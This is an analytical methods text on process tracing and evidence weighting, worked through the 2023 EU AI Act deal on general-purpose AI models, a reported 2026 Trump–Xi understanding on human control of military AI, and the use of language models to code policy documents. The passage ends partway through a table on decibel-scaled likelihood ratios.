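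Three institutions make most EU laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers represent the national governments, each adopt a position on it. Negotiators for all three then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, a role called the presidency.

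Parliament passed 96% of trilogue texts unchanged between 1999 and 2007, according to Wang's undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025). December 2023 is therefore a reasonable date for the outcome, although Parliament did not approve the AI Act until March 13, 2024 (Briganti Dini, *The EU's Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*).

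### Six steps and ten practices

Process tracing has six steps. George's co-author Andrew Bennett and the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel have also compiled a useful checklist of ten practices.

| Step | What the researcher does | Bennett and Checkel's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outcome | Fixes what happened, when, and compared with what | Justify where the story starts |
| 2. Rivals | Lists the explanations that could account for it | Cast the net widely; ask whether the case is easy or hard for each explanation |
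| 3. Chains | Writes each explanation as a sequence of who did what | Deduce the specific process, not just a general cause |
| 4. Predictions | Works out what the record should contain if each chain is true | Be equally tough on every explanation |
| 5. Search | Looks for that evidence | Gather varied evidence and justify when to stop; allow for biased sources; stay open to surprises; compare cases where it helps |
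| 6. Update | Raises or lowers confidence in each explanation | Accept that good process tracing can be inconclusive |

Researchers should stop gathering evidence when more of the same kind no longer changes their assessment, though a surprising conclusion needs more support than an expected one. They often go back a few steps to revise an explanation that the evidence contradicts. In a briefing on process tracing, TASO, a British centre for research on higher education, repeats Bennett and Checkel's warning that the bigger the revision, the more important it is to derive new predictions and test them. Otherwise, researchers can rescue any explanation by explaining away one anomaly at a time.

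### Weaker than which text?

Wang asks why EU lawmakers insisted on strict rules for general-purpose AI and then made major concessions. Whether they made concessions depends on which earlier text the December 2023 deal is compared with. The table below compares it with six, as Wang describes them.

| Date | Text | Duties for general-purpose models | The deal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | None | Stricter |
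| November 2021 | Council draft, Slovenian presidency | None, unless the model had a use that the Act covered | Stricter |
| June 2022 | Council draft, French presidency | Some of the duties for high-risk systems, before release | Looser for most models |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Some high-risk duties, with details to follow within 18 months of the Act taking effect | Hard to rank |
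| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Risk controls, data rules and extensive documentation for every "foundation model", including open-source ones | Looser |
| November 2023 | Paper by France, Germany and Italy | No binding duties on foundation models, only codes of conduct | Stricter |

"Foundation model" was Parliament's term for the more powerful general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, summarises what the negotiators settled on. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the developers who build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source providers have only the last two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", open or closed, must also evaluate and attack their own models, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and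 intrusion. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. (Wang describes this as a speed per second, but it is the total used in training.)

So the claim that the EU weakened its rules is true if the baseline is June 2023 and false if it is April 2021. A researcher who starts from 2021 has to explain why the EU regulated these models at all, while one who starts from June 2023 has to explain why it regulated them less than Parliament wanted. A good answer to one question can be a poor answer to the other. The rest of this analysis addresses the second question, because accounts differ most on it.

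Ordinary bargaining may partly explain why the final rules were looser than Parliament's text. That text was an opening position, and when two institutions bargain, the result usually falls somewhere between their positions, so some loosening was likely even without lobbying. But any explanation of the deal also has to account for how far three governments moved, which ordinary bargaining doesn't explain. In December 2022 the member states agreed that providers of general-purpose AI should have some duties. Eleven months later, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding duties on the most powerful models.

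### Four explanations, written as chains

Each of the following explanations names actors and steps, so that each step can be checked.

| Explanation | Chain of events |
|---|---|
| Lobbying through national governments | European developers object to Parliament's text → they gain access to their own ministers → ministers adopt their objections → governments press them in the Council → negotiators concede |
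| Fear of falling behind the United States | Officials see that American firms lead → they conclude that strict rules would widen the gap → governments push for looser rules, whether or not they have a developer to protect → negotiators concede |
| Deadline pressure | The presidency is about to change and elections are near → those who most want a law fear losing it → they give way on disputed points or postpone them |
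| Learning about the technology | Officials learn how the models work and where the risks lie → they see that a draft covers too much or too little → they redraft it accordingly |

These four explanations don't exclude one another. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with pointing out how much this matters. Evidence for one of two mutually exclusive explanations is evidence against the other, but if the explanations are "coincident", meaning that both causes contribute independently, confirming one doesn't test the other. A document proving that Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, persuaded a minister wouldn't make the deadline explanation more or less likely. Each explanation therefore needs its own tests.

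### Certain predictions and unique predictions

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted predictions by two properties. A prediction is certain if the evidence must exist when the explanation is true. It is unique if no rival explanation would lead us to expect the same evidence. Combining the two properties gives four tests. The table adapts the version in Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), with examples for the lobbying explanation.

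| Test | Certain? | Unique? | Evidence found | Evidence not found | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | No | No | Slight support | Slight doubt | The head of a developer dines with the president |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The explanation survives | The explanation is out | Developers reached ministers before the ministers changed position |
| Smoking-gun | No | Yes | Strong confirmation | Some doubt | A ministry memo gives a developer's objection as the reason for the change |
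| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Confirmation, and rivals are out | The explanation is out | The complete file shows ministers changing position because of the objection |

The memo and the complete file contain the same kind of evidence, but a missing memo may be secret, while the absence of that evidence from a complete file counts against the explanation.

Collier defines the tests by whether passing them is necessary or sufficient for accepting an explanation. In *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns*, MandE News doubts that replacing those terms with certainty and uniqueness helps much. One advantage of the new terms is that, unlike necessity and sufficiency, they come in degrees. These degrees can also be turned into a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under a rival.

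How a researcher classifies a test depends on what they assume. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a racehorse trainer is killed by a savage blow to the head. One suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, owned a possible weapon, so he passes a hoop test. But Simpson was also timid and unthreatening. If Holmes assumes that such a man couldn't have struck the blow, Simpson fails a hoop test and is no longer a suspect. If Holmes thinks timid men sometimes kill, Simpson's timidity is only a straw in the wind. Mahoney notes more generally that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is enough doubt about them. For example, a search for meetings between developers and ministers is a real hoop test only if the lobbying records are close to complete.

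### Did developers win over their own governments?

The lobbying explanation passes its hoop test, which requires that European developers had access to ministers before November 9, 2023, when the three governments announced their opposition at a Council working party. Wang counts 12 meetings from June to November between Aleph Alpha and senior German politicians, including the chancellor and the economy and digital ministers. In August, Aleph Alpha's founder attended a cabinet meeting. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was a shareholder and the public affairs chief of the French developer Mistral AI, founded that April. As minister, O had favoured stronger AI regulation, but in October 2023 he warned that the AI Act could kill the company.

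Passing this test means the explanation can't be ruled out, but it adds little support, because a government that feared falling behind the United States would also have invited its most promising AI companies to talk. The timing is also inconclusive. The founder of Aleph Alpha said the company had done no lobbying before June 2023, which fits the idea that the new access produced the new position. But Parliament also adopted its text that June, so governments reacting to the text alone would have moved at about the same time.

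A better test is whether ministers adopted the developers' objections. On this, Wang relies on LobbyControl, a German campaign group, which found that ministers went through Aleph Alpha's arguments against strict rules one by one. In October, after the economy ministers of France, Germany and Italy met companies from their countries, the German minister, Robert Habeck, said the rules should support innovation and not be too strict on general-purpose AI. This is the strongest evidence for the middle of the chain. It shows that ministers heard the arguments and agreed with them, but not that they had previously disagreed.

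A researcher could look for a ministry paper from the spring of 2023, before the meetings began, that shows whether Germany already opposed strict rules on models. If it did, Aleph Alpha supplied arguments for a decision that officials had already made. A researcher could also compare the wording of Aleph Alpha's submissions to the economy ministry with that of the three governments' joint paper, dated November 19. Both are available, the submissions through FragDenStaat, a German freedom-of-information site. An unusual phrase or a drafting error found in both would come close to a smoking gun. Shared arguments would be weaker evidence, because Google had already told the Commission in July 2022 that strict rules would hurt European companies.

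The evidence is clearer for the last step, from the governments to the deal. The joint paper proposed "model cards", short documents describing what a model can do and how its developer tested it. On November 20, a day after the paper, the Commission circulated a compromise text that included model cards in place of a mandatory assessment of a model's effects on fundamental rights. The governments are the obvious source, but developers had published model cards for years, and one day is very little time for the Commission to have taken the idea from the paper. It may have known about the proposal beforehand or had the same idea independently.

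Wang also compares lobbying in two periods. American companies and trade groups lobbied Parliament hardest in March 2023, when members recorded 67 meetings about the Act, the most in any month. Parliament then adopted a stricter text in June. In the autumn, two small European companies lobbied their own governments, and the rules became looser. Wang infers that access to a home government matters more than money or the number of meetings. But Parliament wrote the June text by itself, while governments helped write the December one. Governments are usually more cautious than Parliament about regulating industry, so their involvement alone could explain why the rules loosened.

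Mistral is also an easy, or most-likely, case for the lobbying explanation, because it had a former minister on its side and its government wanted a national AI champion. Even if its lobbying succeeded, we could learn little from it about countries without such a company.

### Fear of falling behind

If officials feared falling behind, we would expect them to have said so in private as well as in public, and they did. According to Wang, a Commission briefing for a 2023 meeting with Mistral noted that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China, and that relying on foreign companies limited the EU's control over its technology. In *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance*, Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti (2026) call the view that the EU is a relatively weak player in strategic technologies a "widespread diagnosis", but they think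 the story of a Europe held back by its own regulation leaves out much of what the EU has done.

The view that Europe lagged in AI was so widespread that it doesn't easily explain a change. The consulting firm McKinsey had reported on the lag in 2019. The three governments knew about it both in December 2022, when the Council accepted duties for general-purpose AI, and in November 2023, when they rejected binding duties on foundation models. A cause that was present throughout can't account for the difference on its own. The success of ChatGPT may have made a familiar worry urgent, or Mistral and Aleph Alpha may have given governments something to lose. In the second case, the lobbying worked because governments feared falling behind, and the two explanations are parts of one causal chain.

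Italy's position helps separate the two explanations. Lobbying by domestic developers predicts opposition from governments that have such developers, whereas fear of falling behind predicts it from other governments too. Wang names no Italian developer with access like that of Mistral or Aleph Alpha, yet Italy signed the joint paper. This slightly favours the fear explanation, but Italy may have joined France and Germany for diplomatic reasons, or after lobbying that Wang didn't find. A stronger test would be to check, across all 27 member states, whether those without a model developer also wanted looser rules before November.

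Statements of motive are less useful as evidence than they seem. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence in process tracing. A minister who says that strict rules would hand the market to the Americans appears to confess to that fear. But companies were urging ministers to make the same argument. Wang found that both American and European companies built their lobbying on European competitiveness, so the minister's statement could reflect either fear of American competition or the companies' lobbying.

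### The deadline

Spain held the presidency until the end of 2023. Belgium would then have had only a few weeks to finish the negotiations before Parliament broke up for the June 2024 elections. The last trilogue ran over three days in early December.

If the deadline mattered, the concessions should cluster near the end of the negotiations, and they do. The Commission proposed its compromise on November 20, eleven days after the three governments announced their opposition, and negotiators settled the remaining points in the final session. They also postponed what they couldn't agree on, leaving the detailed duties to a code of practice that appeared in July 2025. We would expect postponement under time pressure, but it is weak evidence here because the Council had already postponed the details of its own rules in December 2022, when no deadline was close.

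Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a critical essay on the Act, reports an interview in which Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, also described "enormous time pressure" after ChatGPT and said that "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". Mazzini was explaining why lawmakers added rules on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate process. His explanation answers the question about 2021, where time pressure produced more regulation.

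Deadline pressure can explain the loosening after June 2023 only when combined with an account of who was more afraid of failure. If Parliament and the Commission wanted a law more than the three governments did, the governments could hold out and the deal should have moved towards them. It did so only in part. On November 20 the Commission had proposed heavier duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the final deal lowered this threshold to 10²⁵. The change brought more models under the heavier duties, so this provision tightened in the last three weeks, when the deadline was closest. Wang nevertheless treats the final session as a further retreat, and notes that even the lower threshold left out nearly every model of the time except GPT-4. Time pressure can explain why the deal came when it did much better than it can explain which side gave way.

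### Learning about the technology

Learning best explains why the Act has any rules on these models. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, which lobbied for such rules, says that the institute and others warned the Commission in a 2021 consultation that its proposal did not address general-purpose AI. The French presidency's June 2022 text put duties on such systems five months before ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so the claim that ChatGPT caused the first duties fails a hoop test. The evidence is consistent with the narrower claim that ChatGPT led Parliament to create its special category for foundation models in 2023. That claim leaves open what lawmakers would have done had ChatGPT come out a year later.

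If learning explains the loosening, officials must have learned something between June and December 2023 that made the duties Parliament proposed look excessive. Neither Wang nor Uuk describes a test, an expert report or an incident of that kind. Parliament's own text already treated the more powerful models separately, so the deal's sorting of models by capability can't be what officials learned after June. In October, Microsoft recommended a threshold based on training compute. Google replied that same month that the field was too young for such measures to be a reliable guide to risk.

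The tenfold change in the threshold within three weeks also looks more like bargaining than learning. It would count as learning only if someone had produced new evidence about models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Minutes of the technical meetings might show this, for example if an adviser had presented test results for GPT-4. If the minutes record only offers and counter-offers, the learning explanation would have no remaining support in this period.

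The evidence rules out none of the four explanations, but it now supports some better than others. Deadline pressure gave the three governments leverage, and fear, lobbying, or both gave them a reason to use it. Learning had little effect after June. This ranking could change if the German ministry's papers from the spring turned up, because they bear on the weakest step in the lobbying explanation.

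### Checking an outcome against what a theory predicts

Two studies of the AI Act combine process tracing with congruence testing. In a congruence test, a researcher compares the outcome a theory predicts for the case with what happened. Unlike process tracing, this needs no evidence about the steps that led to the outcome. The test can therefore show that a theory doesn't fit the case, but when a theory does fit, several others may fit as well.

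The demands of the companies involved, as Wang reports them, allow a simple test of who got their way.

| Question | Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Large American companies | December 2023 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should models themselves have binding duties? | No, regulate their applications | Microsoft accepted some; Google opposed them | Yes |
| Should only the most capable have heavier duties? | Mistral: yes | Microsoft: yes, using a compute threshold | Yes |
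| Should providers publish a summary of training data? | Mistral opposed disclosure | Microsoft and Meta opposed a summary of copyrighted data | Yes |
| Should open-source models get lighter treatment? | Yes | Yes, through their trade group | Yes, unless they pose systemic risk |

The European companies lost on their main demand, in the first row, where the deal is closer to what Microsoft had accepted. Both groups won on the second and fourth rows and lost on the third. Where they wanted the same thing, we can't tell from the outcome whose lobbying produced it. To support the theory that European startups had more influence than the American giants, we would need a provision on which they disagreed and the startups won, and the table contains none. The startups' influence may be visible only in how far the three governments went in November, and Parliament may then have reversed some of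 it.

Wang's thesis tests three hypotheses about why the startups succeeded where larger companies had failed. Wang accepts the first, that the startups had exclusive access to their own governments. Wang rejects the second, that they used different tactics or arguments, because both groups argued from competitiveness, met officials privately and spoke to the press. The third is that officials found the startups more credible because they competed with the American companies and stood for European independence in technology. Wang finds indirect signs of this but says that confirming it would require interviews with officials.

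All three hypotheses are versions of the lobbying explanation. The thesis describes the deadline and Europe's weak position in AI, but treats them as background to the lobbying and never tests them as rival explanations. Testing the three hypotheses against each other can show which kind of lobbying worked, but only if lobbying worked at all. Wang also begins the detailed tracing in June 2022, when the Council first put duties on general-purpose AI, so it leaves out the 2021 warnings that support the learning explanation.

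The thesis is otherwise careful about its sources. It uses successive drafts of the law, company position papers, records of lobbying meetings and press reports, and it dates most of the steps. Wang acknowledges that EU limits on disclosure made important documents unavailable and left the causal chain weak in places. This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion that the startups "played a pivotal role", though it does support the view that they had the access and motive to do so and that the timing fits.

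Ronit Justo-Hanani's 2022 article in the journal *Policy Sciences* covers an earlier stage, the reform of EU digital regulation from 2017 that led to the AI Act proposal. It tests three theories, which attribute the reform to economic competition, to the structure of EU institutions and to the preferences of actors within Europe. Working from official documents and secondary accounts, Justo-Hanani concludes that all three factors shaped the reform and together explain its stages, from defining the problem to making the decision.

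That may well be right, since a long reform can have several causes, but readers can't tell which theory could have failed. If competition, institutions and domestic preferences all predict that the EU would regulate AI, the fact that it did supports all three without distinguishing between them. A sharper design would find, for each stage, something the theories predict differently. If institutions were the main cause, the Commission should have wanted to regulate before companies or voters asked for it, whereas if domestic preferences were, those demands should have come first. Dated consultation papers could show the order.

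Competition helps explain why the EU tightened control of AI in Justo-Hanani's account and why it loosened its rules in Wang's. Both could be true, since a government may regulate to set the standards that other countries follow and deregulate to protect a new company. But a theory based on competition can't predict which a government will do unless it specifies when competition leads to tighter rules and when to looser ones. The deciding condition might be whether a domestic developer exists, which a researcher could test on the positions of member states that neither study examines.

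### Six pieces of evidence

These observations bear on why the deal was looser than Parliament's text of June 2023.

1. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha met senior German politicians 12 times, and LobbyControl found that ministers discussed its objections one by one.
2. On November 9, 2023, France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on foundation models, eleven months after the Council had accepted some duties for general-purpose AI.
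3. Italy joined them, although Wang names no Italian developer with access like that of Mistral or Aleph Alpha.
4. The compromise text and the final concessions all came in the last three weeks of negotiations, shortly before Spain's presidency ended.
5. In those same weeks, negotiators lowered the compute threshold for heavier duties from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, which made the rules stricter.
6. The deal kept binding duties on models and a public summary of training content, although Mistral had opposed both kinds of rule.

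## Finding evidence and judging its sources

The records behind the six observations about the EU deal vary in quality. Negotiators' drafts have dates and exact wording, while the claim that ministers went through Aleph Alpha's objections one by one comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. A researcher has to decide how far to believe an observation before asking which explanation it supports.

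| Source | Good for | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and amendments | Dating a change and showing its exact wording | They rarely name whoever asked for it |
| Lobbying registers | Showing who tried to influence which decision | They seldom record what anyone said |
| Public comments | An organisation's stated position and the evidence it chose | Its private requests may differ |
| Court filings | Internal emails and sworn statements | Each side files what helps its case |
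| Company documents and their earlier versions | What a company promised on a given date | The company writes its own reasons for changes |
| Leaks | Internal disagreements and abandoned drafts | The leaker chooses what to release, and when |
| Interviews | Reasons, phone calls and options that nobody wrote down | Memory, motive and confidentiality |

Most of these sources are more useful in combination. A researcher may learn from two drafts that a clause disappeared in a particular week, check a register to see who was lobbying then, and ask an interviewee whether the two were connected. California's quarterly lobbying reports name the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or what it spent on each. Court cases can make internal company records public, as when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI released some of the founders' emails from its early years. The Internet Archive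 keeps dated copies of many web pages, so a researcher can check whether a company changed its framework without recording the change in its log.

### Motive, access and date

To allow for a source's motives, a researcher asks whether the source would have made the same statement if it were false. A company that calls its revised framework stronger would probably say so even if it weren't. A statement against the speaker's own interest is better evidence. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a member of the council that advises North Carolina on AI says that the committee "can't even make that kind of a decision in an official capacity". This is more credible because members of advisory bodies have little reason to understate their own power.

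Access means how the source came to know. Someone who attended a meeting is a better source on it than a colleague who heard about it later. An honest source with partial access can still mislead. For example, a company lawyer who saw only the legal memos may sincerely believe that legal risk drove a decision. People with the best access also tend to have the strongest motives to slant their accounts, so researchers rarely find a source with both good access and little motive to mislead.

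An email from the day of a decision is usually better evidence than a recollection from a year later, because its author didn't yet know how things would turn out. But officials sometimes speak more freely after they leave their jobs, even if they remember events less exactly.

### One interview, many news stories

On November 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed, at talks in Shenzhen the day before, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covered the interview. At least two other news sites ran the Reuters story under the same headline, and The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reworded it. These reports count as one observation because if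 Bessent misdescribed the talks, they are all wrong.

Shared oddities help to trace a story's origin, as they do with copied laws. Reuters quotes Bessent as referring to decisions "that SI make makes", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The News International prints the same garbled phrase, which two reporters would be unlikely to produce if they transcribed the interview separately. On the Chinese side, the government's website, the *People's Daily* and a military news site all carried the same text, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency, Xinhua. Seven web pages therefore contain two accounts. With anonymous sources, it's safer to assume that two stories share an informant unless each has details that the other's informant couldn't have known.

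### When silence counts against an explanation

Missing evidence counts against an explanation only if a researcher would probably have found the evidence had the explanation been true. The rule compares two probabilities:

P(nothing found | explanation true) / P(nothing found | explanation false)

If the ratio is near 1, finding nothing is uninformative. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more finding nothing counts against the explanation.

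Suppose SB 53 lost its audit requirement because a certain developer asked legislators or the governor to remove it. California's legislative committees list the organisations that write to them and often summarise their demands, so a researcher might have an 80% chance of finding such a request there. But the state's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence, so the chance of finding a request to his office might be only 5%. If the developer never asked, neither place will contain a request.

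| Where the developer would have asked | Finding nothing, if it asked | Finding nothing, if it didn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | 20% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Governor's office | 95% | 100% | 0.95 |

A researcher who initially gave the explanation a 50% chance would lower that to 17% after finding no evidence in the committee's files, but only to 49% after finding no letters to the governor.

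A researcher will find a record only if someone made it, outsiders can access it and the researcher looks in the right place. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 80%, the researcher will find the record only 36% of the time. The next section gives a formal correction for sources that reveal evidence selectively.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement that Bessent described. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint position, and doesn't mention military decisions. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

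These accounts don't contradict each other. The leaders may have explicitly agreed on military decisions, or they may have made general remarks about human control that Bessent later described as an agreement. In the interview, he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later of "no major military operation" starting without a human. Only the first wording would cover a drone choosing a single target.

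Earlier talks show how much weight to give the absence of a text. After Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in a statement, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents among the outcomes of Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026.

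Chinese accounts often leave out items that American ones contain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list uses only "AI". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a White House fact sheet from the May 2026 summit included rare earths and China's main readout did not. The lack of a Chinese text is therefore weak evidence against Bessent, but the lack of an American one is stronger evidence because he called the agreement a major achievement of the trip.

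Suppose an explicit agreement would have appeared in at least one government's written statements 70% of the time, and a vague exchange of views 10% of the time. The chance of finding no text is then 30% under the first explanation and 90% under the second, so the lack of text favours a vague exchange by three to one. Bessent's record adds to his credibility. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the May summit had produced nothing signed on AI, but The Standard reports that Beijing then confirmed Bessent's remarks about a planned AI dialogue between the two governments.

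Both governments had mixed motives. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the talks. An unwritten understanding allowed his administration to show progress on safety without accepting a rule. Xi had already called for keeping AI under human control during his September visit to the White House, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so the phrase in November is weak evidence of anything new. If Xi wanted credit for caution, he had reason to publicise an American promise, but a specific one would also restrict China's own forces. Both countries had declined to join a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, although China's delegate spoke there in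 favour of "human-centered" military AI.

The easiest test would be a reporter's question to China's Foreign Ministry, which publishes transcripts such as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 18, 2026*. A clear confirmation would show that the leaders had agreed on something, while an answer that only repeated Xinhua's text would suggest that their exchange was vague. The interpreters' notes would show the exact words, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. The agenda of the new AI dialogue could also help if it covered military decisions.

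None of this would show that the agreement changed anything, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now, a researcher compiling a list of international AI agreements should enter this one as reported by one side, using Bessent's narrower wording.

### Interviews

Interviews can help explain what researchers find in documents, as in Gaikwad and colleagues' study of how North Carolina governs its own use of AI. They read 49 documents from 19 states, 31 of them from or about North Carolina. They also interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before it released its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. The documents show that agencies must notify people affected by AI, but that those people have no enforceable rights. The interviews suggested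 two reasons for this. Binding rights need legislation, and members said that some commitments would have taken more staff than the agencies had.

But these were insiders explaining the limits of their own plan, and a staff shortage is a more comfortable explanation than industry pressure. One member did warn that the large model providers had "enormous influence". The legislators who had left two relevant bills in committee since 2025 could have provided a harder test of the staffing explanation.

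**Sampling.** Interviewers usually choose people based on what those people were in a position to see, a method called purposive sampling. Gaikwad and colleagues used public membership records to cover all four of the council's subcommittees. Asking interviewees to suggest others can reach people who aren't on any list, but the suggestions tend to stay within one side. For a bill, it helps to start separate chains of referrals from supporters, opponents and neutral staff, and to report who refused to be interviewed.

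**Anonymity.** The researcher and interviewee should agree in advance whether the researcher may name or quote the interviewee, because people understand "off the record" differently. In a small group, a job title can identify someone. Gaikwad and colleagues omitted roles and subcommittees, and left the pseudonym off the most specific remarks, so that readers couldn't combine several quotations to identify the speaker. Without these details, though, readers can't judge the speaker's motive or access. A description such as "attended the drafting meetings" gives them some of that information.

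**Non-disclosure agreements.** In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI later released former employees from those terms. While such agreements are in force, researchers cannot treat former employees' silence as evidence that nothing went wrong. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the authorities or to managers, but not those who talk to researchers. Researchers should ask every interviewee whether an agreement limits what they can say, and report how many said yes.

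People tend to remember having expected whatever happened. Interviewing them before the outcome is known avoids this problem, and Gaikwad and colleagues did this for their first five interviews. They interviewed different people in the second round, so they couldn't check whether anyone's account had changed. When only later interviews are possible, the interviewer should ask an open question first, then show a dated document to help the person place events in order.

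Gaikwad and colleagues argued that nine interviews were enough because their question was narrow and their interviewees knew the process well. They didn't rely on the usual rule of stopping when new evidence changes nothing. As a rough check, if 20% of the people involved would give a different account, nine interviewees chosen at random would include none of them 13% of the time. If 10% would, the chance is 39%. Purposive samples can do better, but only if the researcher looks for dissenters.

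### Evidence in public comments

US agencies often invite written public comments before making a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical information. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, and filed freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not published. After dropping duplicates, short attachments and files such as images, they analysed 2,664.

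Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Self-citation was common in every group, but a few organisations accounted for over half of it.

Most of the comments that Tran and colleagues dropped for being short came from individuals, so the results mainly describe people and organisations that write at length. The study also covers only requests that led to a government response. Businesses may present evidence in private meetings, which this data doesn't cover, so low citation rates in public comments don't show that they supply little evidence overall.

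Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency's mention of a comment is therefore much weaker evidence of influence than an unusual phrase that appears in both the comment and the final rule.

### Reading documents in bulk with language models

Both research teams used language models to process more text than they could easily code by hand. Tran and colleagues used one model to extract citations from every comment and another to classify the sources that simple rules couldn't identify. Gaikwad and colleagues used models to propose labels for passages in the public documents, but did not give the models the interview transcripts and left judgments about legal force to people.

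Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that the scores models give AI policies vary with the prompt and the model, and that the value judgments behind those scores are rarely visible. They therefore developed explicit scoring criteria with help from experts. A researcher on a small project can serve the same purpose by using written rules and blind coding, as with human coders, and by recording the exact model, prompt and date.

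A single accuracy figure can be misleading. Gaikwad and colleagues compared the models' coding with human coding on 100 yes-or-no decisions and found 97% agreement, with a kappa of 0.808. Together, these figures imply about 84% agreement by chance, which happens when roughly nine in ten answers are the same. The three mismatches could therefore affect about a third of the uncommon answers, which are often the ones that matter.

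Tran and colleagues tested their extraction model against 101 comments that they had marked by hand. For sentences citing evidence, precision (the share of extracted sentences that were correct) was 82%, and recall (the share of correct sentences that the model extracted) was 90%. The model that classified sources did better, but it was tested only on the half of its labels for which it had reported high confidence. People checked 623 of those labels and found 620 correct, which puts the error rate for that half below about 1.5%. People coded the other half themselves.

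Errors do the most damage when they differ between the groups being compared. Suppose universities and businesses each cite 20 sources per comment, but the model finds 90% of the citations in the universities' neat reference lists and 70% of the businesses' scattered links. The results would show 18 citations per comment for universities and 14 for businesses, although the true numbers are equal. Researchers should therefore check precision and recall separately for each group.

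Checking only what a model found won't reveal what it missed. Suppose a model searches 1,000 passages of company frameworks for clauses about halting development and finds 30. A researcher rereads a random 150 of the other 970 and finds no missed clauses. A rule of thumb then puts the upper limit on the share of rejected passages containing a missed clause at 3/150, or 2%, so up to 19 could still be missing. That may be acceptable for a count across the industry, but not for a claim that a particular company has no such clause. For this reason, Gaikwad and colleagues read the decisive documents in full, and when they find no provision, they say only that they did not identify one.

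## Putting numbers on the evidence

Van Evera's four tests sort evidence one piece at a time. A researcher with several pieces that differ in strength and sometimes conflict still has to combine them, and most do so intuitively. Bayesian process tracing combines them with simple arithmetic instead, but the numbers that go into it are hard to choose.

### Odds and decibels

Bayes' rule is simplest when written with odds. To compare two explanations of the same outcome, a researcher calculates

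posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio₁ × likelihood ratio₂ × …

The prior odds are the odds on one explanation against its rival before the researcher looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Each piece of evidence contributes one likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a political scientist and a physicist, recommend converting the ratios to decibels, the scale used for loudness:

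weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Weights in decibels can be added, whereas likelihood ratios have to be multiplied, and evidence for the rival hypothesis gets a negative number. Fairfield and Charman also argue that people can judge very strong evidence better in decibels than in percentages, because they perceive sound and light on a roughly logarithmic scale.

| Decibels | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become | Comparison |
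|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 56% | About the finest change in belief a person can reliably judge |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | The smallest noticeable change in loudness |
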